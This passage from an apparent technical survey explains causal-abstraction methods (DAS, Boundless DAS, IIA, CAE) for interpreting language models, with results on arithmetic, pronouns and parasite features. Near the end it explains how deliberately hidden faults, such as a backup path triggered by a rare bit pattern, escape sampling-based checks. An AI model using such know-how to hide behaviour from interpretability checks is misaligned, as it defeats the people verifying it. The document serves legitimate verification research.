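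DAS can find a variable that spans more than one direction. For example, the months of the year might lie on a circle, which fits in a two-dimensional subspace that DAS can swap as a whole. But if a network stores one variable as the angle of an arrow in a plane and another as the arrow's length, no choice of straight axes separates them, so a swap that changes one will usually change the other. A nonlinear map could separate them, but more flexible maps also make it easier to pass the test by accident.

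Linear evidence about one variable says little about the next, so experimenters have to check each variable separately.

### Boundless DAS and the price task

The original method requires choosing a subspace size, and a site with 1,024 dimensions has 1,024 possible sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removes this choice with a method called Boundless DAS. Boundless DAS replaces the zeros and ones in *m* with weights between 0 and 1, so a coordinate can come partly from the source and partly from the base. A trainable boundary determines where the weights fall from near 1 to near 0. The boundary sharpens during training until every coordinate comes entirely from one input or the other.

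Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and Alpaca was correct 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
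| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds, as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two models with boundary checks match Alpaca about as well as its own error rate allows. The other two score less than halfway between the random baseline and that level. The checks are clearest around layer 10, just after the price in the prompt, and Alpaca later copies them to the final position, where it produces the answer. The alignments already learned still work almost as well when the bounds change or when the prompt includes irrelevant text or asks for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

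This 2023 work was the first to apply causal abstraction to a general-purpose language model of this size. The subspaces were not very precise, though, since each variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

Experimenters also need to know the correct answer after every swap, so they usually write the high-level model as a working program. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Its method needs a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it gets the rest from the network. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. If the correct option is second in the base and fourth in the source, the network should choose the base question's fourth option after the swap. The method performed about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training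 time.

Their results also suggest that training the subspace on the network's own probabilities can work better than training it on the correct answers. They used school science questions, about a fifth of which the network got wrong. On test pairs where the network had answered the source question wrongly, a swap carried the network's wrong answer over 86% of the time when the subspace was trained on the network's probabilities, and 72% of the time when it was trained on the correct answers. Anyone who extracts a world model needs to know what the network computes, including its mistakes.

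### Adding months in Llama

Earlier studies mostly used DAS to confirm hypotheses, but by 2026 researchers could use it to find out how a language model works. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with questions about weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

They looked for three variables: the starting value, the offset and the result. Swapping the starting value from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should make Llama answer December. They found all three at the last word position, around layer 18 of 32. The starting value and the offset were present just before the layer's MLP, which transforms the activations at each position separately, and the result was present just after it.

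| Task | Starting value | Offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These are IIA scores on 512 test pairs for each task. The subspaces used 8 of the 4,096 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for the other tasks. After the MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, so Llama seems to combine the inputs in this block.

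The scores do not show how Llama combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Llama represents the months in a circle, so to find the month six months after August, it might move six steps around the circle. It might also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. Both procedures have the same three variables and predict the same swap results. To distinguish them, Feucht and colleagues swapped between tasks. When they copied the result from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this kind of swap produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never produced a month. Llama therefore adds the two numbers before converting the sum to a month.

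This also explains some of Llama's errors. It often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but on month questions that it answered wrongly, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so the mistake often happens when Llama converts the sum to a month.

The sum itself is an example of a distributed variable. Llama represents it as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. Only 28 neurons in the MLP do most of the computation, in separate groups for the different circles. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%.

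The account is still incomplete. For ordinary addition, DAS could not separate the two numbers before the MLP, perhaps because Llama had already begun to mix them. The weekday variables scored above 98%, but Llama seems to number the days strangely, with Monday as 5, and Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand why. A high IIA can therefore show where a variable is even when we can't fully translate its values. The test pairs also came only from questions that Llama answers correctly, which excludes about a third of the month questions.

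### Pronouns and competing mechanisms

Language models often use the wrong pronoun for someone. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with short passages that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model might fill in "they" because it has linked that pronoun to the technician, "she" because it is the most recent pronoun, or "he" because of a stereotype about technicians. The team treated each of these three explanations as a high-level model and used Boundless DAS to look for it in six language models.

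The search found a subspace for every mechanism in every model, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subspaces for all three mechanisms were in layer 8. In Gemma-2-9B, the link to the technician and the most recent pronoun both scored 1.00 in layer 10, while the stereotype scored 0.90 in layer 15.

But different mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so a subspace can score well without encoding the mechanism it is named for. Trinley and colleagues therefore built test sets to isolate each mechanism. On the set for the link to the technician, Gemma's score for that mechanism fell from 1.00 to 0.52. They also tested each learned rotation on the sets for the other mechanisms. The rotation for the most recent pronoun behaved differently from the others, but those for the link and the stereotype tended to succeed and fail together. They describe three separable subspaces,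 but their evidence is better for two.

They then modelled each network's choices as a weighted combination of the three mechanisms. The predicted and actual pronoun probabilities had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the link to the technician made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. So intervening on a mechanism's subspace can change the answer even if that mechanism does little to help predict what the network normally does.

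### The missing carry

When people add numbers by hand, they carry a 1 to the next column whenever a column reaches 10. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for this variable in Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but swapping it rarely had the predicted effect. Dalton used 64 test pairs in which changing the carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer in one pair for an early version of the model and in eight pairs for the final version. Copying all the activations at eight neighbouring positions never produced the predicted answer.

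Other models show a similar pattern. Muratore and Mathis list DAS scores from a public benchmark. For the carry, DAS scored 35% at the best layer of Gemma-2-2B and 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while a random subspace scored 26%. On simple multiple-choice questions, DAS scored between 91% and 100% for the position of the correct option and for the answer itself.

Dalton suggests that the carry might be spread out or nonlinear, that the experiments might have tested the wrong place or trained the rotation badly, or that the models might not use a carry at all. For Llama, the last explanation looks quite likely. Feucht and colleagues found the whole sum in the same model with an IIA of 96.6%, and a network that finds the sum from its positions on several circles does not need to work column by column. The small recurrent network that MIPS turned into Python did store a carry, but it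 received its numbers one digit at a time. For Olmo, nobody has yet found an alternative high-level model that passes the test, so we can't tell whether DAS missed a carry or Olmo doesn't use one.

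## Can a network pass the test without using the model?

A successful search, like a failed one, can leave us unsure whether a network uses a variable, because a flexible enough alignment map between the network and the high-level model can do the high-level model's computation itself. The swaps then have the predicted effects even though the network doesn't compute the variable. A safety proof that relied on this kind of spurious alignment would be about a mechanism the network doesn't have.

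### Any algorithm fits any network

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the theory of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without the restriction. If the map may transform a layer's activations in any way that it can also undo, then some map perfectly matches any network to any high-level model that solves the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

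- We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. This is almost certain for a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random starting weights, if its activations have unlimited precision.
- From every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the high-level variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
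- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns how the network solves the task.

A network that adds three digits illustrates the idea of the proof. In one of its layers, each of the 1,000 inputs has its own activation pattern. We give each input a code number and choose a map that translates its pattern into new coordinates, each of which contains the whole code. We then copy one coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3), so that coordinate has the source's code and the others have the base's. No input produces this mixture in an ordinary run, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into. We choose a pattern that makes the later layers output 12, as the hypothesis *S* = *a* + *b* predicts.

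We can do this for all 999,000 pairs of different inputs. Activations are real numbers, so infinitely many patterns lead to an output of 12, and we can give each pair a different one. The map is then a lookup table of the high-level model's predictions, and the network only has to turn activations into outputs. With different entries in the table, the same construction would support *S* = *b* + *c*.

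Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. Building it takes complete knowledge of the network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. So they also tested which maps training produces.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The team replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network. They first returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both fail to match. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it could no longer be used to locate the comparisons. The most complex reversible network also reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance, on a network with random weights that had not learned the task.

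The hypothesis that the network stores a copy of the first object still failed, scoring around 50% with every kind of map. The reversible network used as the map was probably too small to make this hypothesis pass. When trained on 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million, it scored over 99% on those same 1,000, so it could memorise a small set of answers but not the full set.

The results for language models are more striking. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on prompts in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Before training, none of the language models could do the task, yet the reversible map reached a perfect IIA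 in all four. After training, only the two larger ones could do the task, but the map also aligned the two smaller ones with the high-level model, with somewhat lower scores.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover networks with random layers. These networks can still score perfectly because a swap between two different inputs doesn't test what the network answers without a swap. Random layers preserve enough information to identify the prompt, and the map can learn which activations make the remaining layers output each name.

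The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after this change, so its score did not reflect it. The IIA for rotations followed the model's accuracy much more closely and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

The test prompts in these experiments were new but reused names from the training prompts. With separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained version of the largest model. On the trained version, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably well. The earlier success on untrained networks therefore probably depended on memorising names. This makes the theorem less damaging in practice than it first appears, as long as experimenters test their maps on material that rules out this kind of memorisation.

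### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Experimenters who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, such as the angle of an arrow. If they allow nonlinear maps, a high score may come from computation in the map instead of in the network. Nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, which a compromise would require.

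Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a simple probe can miss information and a complex one can memorise answers. They tried controlling for how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but none of these settled the argument.

The team advises choosing maps case by case, and using linear ones where there is reason to believe the variable is linear. They were inclined to think it was linear in Pythia, because the rotations' scores followed the model's accuracy, but they could not justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests even a rotation can learn part of a task.

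### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) had already described one way that linear maps can be misleading. According to *Parasite Features*, this illusion combines two directions in a network's activations. One varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, so it does not vary with the input, but it would affect the output if it did.

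Suppose neuron *d* is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but has no effect on later layers. Neuron *m* is 0 on every input, but raising it above 0.5 would make the network answer "yes", and lowering it below −0.5 would make it answer "no". The network normally computes its answers without using either neuron. Swapping either neuron alone doesn't change the answer. But if we swap the component along the diagonal between them, from a "yes" source into a "no" base, the base moves from *d* = −1, *m* = 0 to *d* = 0, *m* = 1, and the network answers "yes". The opposite swap produces "no". Every swap along the diagonal therefore has the predicted effect, and DAS could find this diagonal because it is a 45° rotation of the neuron axes.

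Wu, Geiger (a co-author of the original paper) and others replied in 2024 that a swap is not necessarily wrong just because it uses a direction that later layers ignore. A network might write one variable across both neurons, so that *d* and *m* rise and fall together, while later layers read only *m*. The diagonal is then where the network stores the variable, and a rule against ignored directions would reject this correct alignment.

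The reply is convincing about ignored directions, but it doesn't justify relying on a swap that depends on a dormant neuron. The swaps give the same results whether *m* is dormant or carries the variable, so experimenters also have to measure *m*'s activity in ordinary runs.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that this problem can arise even when the direction that steers the output is not dormant and the network uses the direction that separates the inputs for something else. An alignment map creates a parasite feature when it joins two such directions that the network itself does not connect.

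In the copy network, for example, the output is a copy of *q* = *a* + *b* + *c*. Swapping *p* = *a* + *b* while holding *q* and *r* = *c* fixed has no effect, so the hypothesis *S* = *a* + *b* is false. But a linear map can replace the coordinate *q* with *q* − *p*, and the swap then holds *q* − *p* fixed instead of *q*.

| | *p* | *q* (output) | *r* | *q* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
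| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Base after swapping *p*, with *q* and *r* fixed | 9 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Base after swapping *p*, with *q* − *p* and *r* fixed | 9 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

Keeping *q* − *p* fixed forces *q* to rise by as much as *p*, so the output becomes 12, as the false hypothesis predicts. Its predictions are also correct for all one million pairs. In the new coordinates, the output is *p* + (*q* − *p*), or (*a* + *b*) + *c*, which is how the split network computes its answer. A map that only subtracts one neuron from another therefore removes the difference between the two networks.

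The general formula shows where this freedom comes from. If a linear map swaps one coordinate, the new activations are

*h* = *b* + ⟨*u*, *s* − *b*⟩ *w*

where *b* and *s* are the base and source activations. The angle brackets mean that we multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The swap reads the difference between source and base along the direction *u*, and writes it along the direction *w*. In the copy network, *u* reads only *p*, while *w* changes *p* and *q* together. A general linear map can choose *u* and *w* almost independently, provided that ⟨*u*, *w*⟩ = 1, but a rotation has to read and write along the same direction.

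This reduces the risk of using rotations but doesn't eliminate it. No rotation lets the copy network pass perfectly, but one would if *p* and *r* were twice as large. Doubling them wouldn't change the network's behaviour, because neither neuron affects the output.

*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever three conditions hold:

- Some direction steers the output. Moving far enough one way along it produces one behaviour, and moving far enough the other way produces the other.
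- Some direction, not parallel to the steering direction, separates the inputs into two groups with a clear gap between them.
- The groups are tight enough, and far enough from the points where the output changes, that the map can scale its swaps correctly. A swap between groups then always changes the behaviour, and a swap within a group never does.

The network does not have to connect the two directions. A second theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between the groups. The groups therefore have to be further apart to begin with, just as *p* had to be larger in the copy network.

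### Verbs that agree with gender

To find out whether such directions exist in real language models, the team invented a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

The team used maps slightly richer than those in DAS. These maps rotate the activations, apply a further linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swap one of the two. In Pythia-1B, the swaps strongly shifted the choice between singular and plural verbs according to the gender of the source's subject. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps at the best layer multiplied the odds of the rule's predicted verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for an ordinary rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by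 about 12. Ordinary rotations may therefore find parasites in that model too, but the team does not settle this.

Nobody would seriously propose this rule, so the parasite does little harm. A parasite that resembles a plausible variable is a bigger problem.

### The carry in Llama

People have proposed that language models carry a 1 when they add. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but ordinary DAS had trouble finding a carry in it, while the slightly richer map succeeded. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should make Llama answer 81. Swaps of this kind with the richer map produced the predicted answers with high accuracy.

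The team then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and accuracy was at least 96.6% every time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer when the last digits sum to 10 or more. If the map can attach any of these effects to the carry, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama uses a carry.

The team also removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found and let Llama finish the calculation. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that Llama does not depend on the subspace to add. Networks can compensate when experimenters remove a component, so other parts might have taken over something the subspace does in ordinary runs. Accuracy also fell slightly more than when the team removed random subspaces, which left it at 99.12% on average with a standard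 deviation of 0.13 points.

Feucht and colleagues located the whole sum in Llama just after the MLP in layer 18, so Llama has probably already added the two numbers by layer 20, where *Parasite Features* examined the carry. This suggests that the map can read whether the original digits called for a carry and shift the finished sum by 10, although Llama itself never connects these steps. Llama could still have a genuine carry that it stores nonlinearly.

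### Activations that never occur naturally

A swap can also mislead by putting the network into a state it would not reach by itself. When experimenters swap all the activations at a site, the new activations at least come from a real run. DAS swaps only part of the activations at a site, and the resulting mix of source and base activations may never occur in a real run.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain this with a geometric example. Suppose the natural values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), copying the first coordinate from the source produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Some swap will leave the region of natural values unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. The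 team also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found such divergence in all of them.

Divergence is often harmless, for instance if later layers ignore the unusual part. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that gives a positive score to inputs of class A and a score of 0 to inputs of class B. When they add the average difference in activations between the classes to the activations for a B input, the score becomes positive, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference to recognise A. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole score comes from a neuron that is inactive on every natural input.

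The damage may also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can push the decision towards a third class, C. With the altered activations, the network chooses A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the intervention, the network never chooses C when the signal is below 1. Experimenters who tested only signals below 0.75 would conclude that the intervention was safe.

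Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by training the alignment map with a penalty that pulls the swapped activations towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In the price task that Wu and colleagues used for Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty produced maps that worked better on classes unlike those in training. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

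Staying close to natural activations does not rule out parasites either. In the copy network, the spurious swap ends at *p* = 9, *q* = 12 and *r* = 3. The input (4, 5, 3) produces the same state, so nothing about it would look unusual.

### Several algorithms for one network

A network can also fit more than one high-level model even when the map has no flaws, as Méloux, Maniu and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). This problem is called non-identifiability because the tests cannot identify a single correct algorithm.

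The earlier network stores its digits in separate neurons and adds them only at the end. We can treat either *a* + *b* or *b* + *c* as its variable, and both hypotheses pass every possible interchange intervention without a rotation. One implies that the network adds *a* and *b* first, and the other that it adds *b* and *c* first, but the network doesn't add any two digits first.

For a safety proof, this is less serious than a parasite. Both high-level models correctly describe how the output depends on the stored digits, so a proof that needs only that dependence could use either. Inferring the order of the steps from either model would be a mistake. The problem becomes serious if two models agree on every tested input but differ on others, because the test then gives no reason to prefer one. Parasites make such alternatives more common. In Llama, the carry that adds 10 has nine alternatives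 that add something else.

### What the checks rule out

Restricting the map to rotations largely rules out lookup tables. If only one of Llama's 4,096 rotated dimensions is swapped, training can choose only its direction, which leaves 4,095 adjustable numbers and little room for memorising. The restriction also rules out some parasites, including the perfect match for the original copy network. But it can reject variables that a network stores nonlinearly. It also depends arbitrarily on scale, since doubling two idle neurons was enough to defeat it.

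Held-out data can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, as the new names did with the untrained Pythia model, but not one that has learned a real regularity of the wrong kind. *Parasite Features* demonstrates this with short reviews, such as one that calls a concert impressive and rewarding. The team trained a map to change Llama's judgement of a review's sentiment according to whether the subject was entertainment or food. None of the test nouns or adjectives had appeared in training, yet swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by about 37. Swaps within a topic revealed the problem, because they should not have changed the judgement but typically shifted the odds about fourfold.

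Ablation, or removing the subspace that the map has found, can show that a network works without that subspace. If the network fails after ablation, the result is harder to interpret. Removing *p* and *q* from the copy network would destroy its answer, because *q* is the answer, but this would not show that the network uses *p*. Ablation is therefore best at exposing parasites whose steering direction is unimportant in ordinary runs.

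Plotting the intervention landscape is more informative. The team took the two dimensions found by each of the richer maps, moved randomly chosen prompts to points across this plane, and recorded how the output changed. For comparison, they used ordinary subject-verb agreement, which Pythia-1B does follow. In that case, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the carry and the gender rule, both groups of prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. One diagonal separated the groups, and moving along the other changed the output.

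Such a plot can show that the direction that separates the inputs is not the one that controls the output. It would show this for the copy network, because the output would change along *q* but not along *p*. However, the method is hard to extend beyond two dimensions, and a right angle between the directions suggests, but does not prove, that they are unrelated.

Experimenters can also use the same kind of map to test a hypothesis they know is false. If the map succeeds with the false hypothesis, its success with the real one means little, which is why the carry that adds 7 is such damaging evidence. If it fails, the real hypothesis becomes more credible, but only somewhat, because the false one may have lacked a convenient pair of directions. The check takes little compute for models of this size. On a single graphics processor, training a map for one layer took 2 minutes for the gender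 rule and 95 minutes for the carry.

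## What does a partly correct abstraction tell us?

Even a genuine alignment is rarely exact. For example, DAS scored 85.2% for the result of Llama's month calculations, but we can't tell from that score which swaps failed or how badly. Anyone who wants to use the high-level model in a proof needs to know both.

### Average and worst-case error

When Beckers and Halpern defined constructive abstraction, they named approximate abstraction as the next step, because real mappings between levels are usually only roughly correct. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) then defined it. Its main example is a model of El Niño that replaces a grid of Pacific wind speeds and sea temperatures with one variable for wind and one for temperature. The model predicts the effects of interventions only roughly.

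Their definition measures how far apart the two sides of the equation for exact transformation are. It needs a distance *d* between high-level states, such as the difference between two outputs. The high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α if

*d*( τ(*N*(*i*)), *H*(ω(*i*)) ) ≤ α for every permitted intervention *i*

α is the worst-case error under the permitted interventions, and if it is 0, the abstraction is exact. A worst-case error is easy to use in a proof. For example, if the high-level model never outputs more than 20 and α is 2, the network never outputs more than 22 under those interventions. Researchers choose the distance to suit their purpose and can give no weight to variables they don't care about. For a safety proof, the distance has to count every variable in the specification.

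Beckers and colleagues also give two definitions for cases where we know how likely each input is. One averages the distance over inputs for each intervention and takes the largest average. The other replaces the average with the probability that the distance is at least some size β, which is useful when only large errors matter. For example, a model off by 1 on 10% of inputs has the same average error as one off by 10 on 1% of inputs. But if β is 5, the first model's probability of an error that large is 0 and the second's is 1%.

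Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as another kind of approximate abstraction. It counts each swap as a match or a failure and averages over all inputs and interventions. The average can hide where the failures occur. Suppose we test two networks for the variable *S* = *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are digits. The first network's failures are scattered evenly over all the swaps. The second network fails whenever the source has *S* = 9, which is true of 10% of inputs.

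| | Scattered failures | Failures only when *S* is set to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| IIA over all pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when *S* is set to 9 | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy when *S* is set to another value | 90% | 100% |
| Error rate for the worst intervention, averaged over inputs | 10% | 100% |

The strictest definition can't distinguish these networks either, because each fails on some pair. Our preference between them depends on whether we know about the pattern. If we don't, the second network is more dangerous, because it could receive a long run of inputs with *S* = 9 and fail on all of them. If we do, we can rely on the high-level model of the second network for every other value of *S*, whereas the first network could fail for any value.

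The average also depends on how experimenters choose the interventions. If they sample *S* uniformly from its 19 possible values instead of drawing random source inputs, 9 comes up only 5.3% of the time. The second network's score then rises to 94.7%, although the network has not changed.

A worst-case error can be too strict, since many low-level interventions can count as the same high-level one. For example, a room's average temperature could be set to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. No ordinary heater does this, so Beckers and colleagues let modellers assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out an intervention. Interchange interventions are restricted in a similar way, since they use only activations that some input produces. But an attacker who searches for strange inputs may find some that produce similarly unusual activations.

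Small changes in a network can also cause large errors at the high level. Suppose the value map for *S* rounds an activation to the nearest whole number. If compressing the network moves that activation from 8.49 to 8.51, *S* changes from 8 to 9. Beckers and colleagues show that the error can grow by a factor that depends on the map, so we can't assume that a high-level model of the original network is as accurate for the compressed one.

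### Which metrics recognise a wrong explanation?

An error measure should be low for correct explanations and high for wrong ones. We can't check this on most neural networks because nobody knows the correct explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems whose explanations are known. The systems include a gas of colliding particles, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor simulated down to its transistors, and a small transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program.

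For each system, the team wrote the correct high-level model and alignment map by hand. They also made wrong versions, for example by replacing one kind of logic gate with another. They tried more than thirty metrics, scaled so that 0 means no error and 1 means the largest possible error. A good metric had to score a correct explanation at most 0.10 and a wrong one at least 0.15.

Metrics that compare only outputs did poorly, as did metrics that compare how sensitive the two models are to each input, or how much information their variables contain. Causal metrics were the most reliable, but only one of them passed every test. This was the team's own causal abstraction error (CAE), which is the average size of the mismatch:

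CAE = average over *i* of *D*( τ(*N*(*i*)), *H*(ω(*i*)) )

Here *D* is a measure of difference, like *d* above. One version of the procedure works as follows:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables at random, and a random value for each.
2. Choose low-level values that the alignment map translates into these values, and force the system to take them.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random noise. These are the low-level variables that the high-level model ignores.
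4. Run both models and measure how far apart they are on the variables of interest.
5. Repeat this and average the results.

Another version starts with a random low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. Unlike IIA, both versions can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. They also test the unmapped variables, which matters because leaving a variable out of an explanation implies that it has no effect.

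The team built six small systems, each with a fault that is hard to see from ordinary behaviour. They report these results:

| Fault | IIA | CAE without step 3 | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped variable scales the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Two unmapped variables can open a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but the next step compensates | Missed | Detected | Detected |
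| The explanation includes an effect that does not exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation is wrong only for values that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation omits a real effect of an intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The first three misses follow from how IIA works. In the third system, for example, the real intermediate value is 2*x*, and the output adds 3 to it. The wrong explanation uses 3*x* as the intermediate value, then multiplies it by two thirds and adds 3. The two models have the same output after every swap, so only a metric that depends on the intermediate value itself can distinguish them.

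Two other IIA results are puzzling. In the last system, copying the intermediate value from another run changes the real output, but the explanation predicts no change. IIA should have detected that fault. In the fifth system, IIA should have missed the fault, because swaps copy only values that some input produces. The team's version of IIA may differ from the usual one, so these two rows are weak evidence about IIA in general. The case for testing intermediate and unmapped variables doesn't depend on them.

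### How far to trust a low CAE

CAE usually needed only about 30 interventions to separate wrong explanations from correct ones, and the team ran all its experiments on a laptop. Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one test, the compiled transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the wrong explanation failed only when the smallest number came first, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. A 95% chance of detecting the error required roughly 2.5ℓ interventions. The transformer's size affected this number only through ℓ.

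Finding an error that affects a fraction *p* of cases generally takes a number of interventions proportional to 1/*p*. For example, about 3,000 interventions give a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one case in 1,000. This makes it practical to find ordinary mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones, which can be made extremely rare. The backup path in the second system opens when two unmapped variables differ, which random noise soon causes. If it opened only when 40 such variables had one exact pattern of zeros and ones, noise would open it about once in a trillion trials.

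CAE has other limits. At most two of the ten main systems have unmapped variables, and the paper's appendices disagree about one of them. The evidence for step 3 therefore comes mainly from the two small systems designed to need it. Noise can also make a correct explanation look worse, which slowed detection in the fifth small system. This could be a serious problem in a language model, where a high-level model of one task would leave most activations unmapped. Many of those activations help produce fluent text, so overwriting them all would probably ruin the output even if the explanation were correct.

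Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that CAE does not rule out elaborate alignment maps built just to pass the test. For example, the spurious alignment that uses *q* − *p* as a coordinate in the copy network has a CAE of 0 because it always predicts the right output and the only unmapped neuron has no effect.

Finally, CAE as the team uses it is an average, so a network that fails only for *S* = 9 could have a low CAE. The formula also allows the maximum instead, but we can't measure the maximum by sampling, because the sample might miss a worse case. One advantage of the average is that errors at most add up when people stack explanations. If a mid-level model describes a network with a CAE of 0.02, and a simpler model describes the mid-level one with a CAE of 0.03, the simpler model describes the network with a CAE of at most 0.05. This holds for one particular choice of *D*, and only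 if the interventions tested at the different levels correspond.

The gas simulation suggests that it may be more useful to report an abstraction's error under different conditions than as a single average. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure from volume and temperature with a CAE of 0.023. The Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, had a CAE of 0.014. As density increased from 0.05 to 0.85 (in the simulation's units), the error of the ideal gas law rose steadily. The Van der Waals equation stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law did, but above 0.45 both had errors close to 1. Both also failed at low temperatures, where the particles cluster together. An average over all densities and temperatures would make either law look mediocre, but engineers use them successfully because they know when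 each one applies.

### Finding the inputs for which a model works

Physicists know in advance that density and temperature matter to a gas. For a neural network, we usually have to find out which inputs a high-level model applies to. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose four steps for doing this:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps are not just ordinary mistakes.
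2. Find a candidate alignment, using DAS or another method. The remaining steps are most useful if its IIA is well above chance but far from perfect.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps match the high-level model. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

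Finding the largest group in which every pair is linked can take too long, so the team uses a quick search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked. The team also allows 2% of links to be missing, which keeps a few failed swaps from breaking up an otherwise consistent group. Geiger and colleagues looked for groups with no failures in their 2021 study of BERT.

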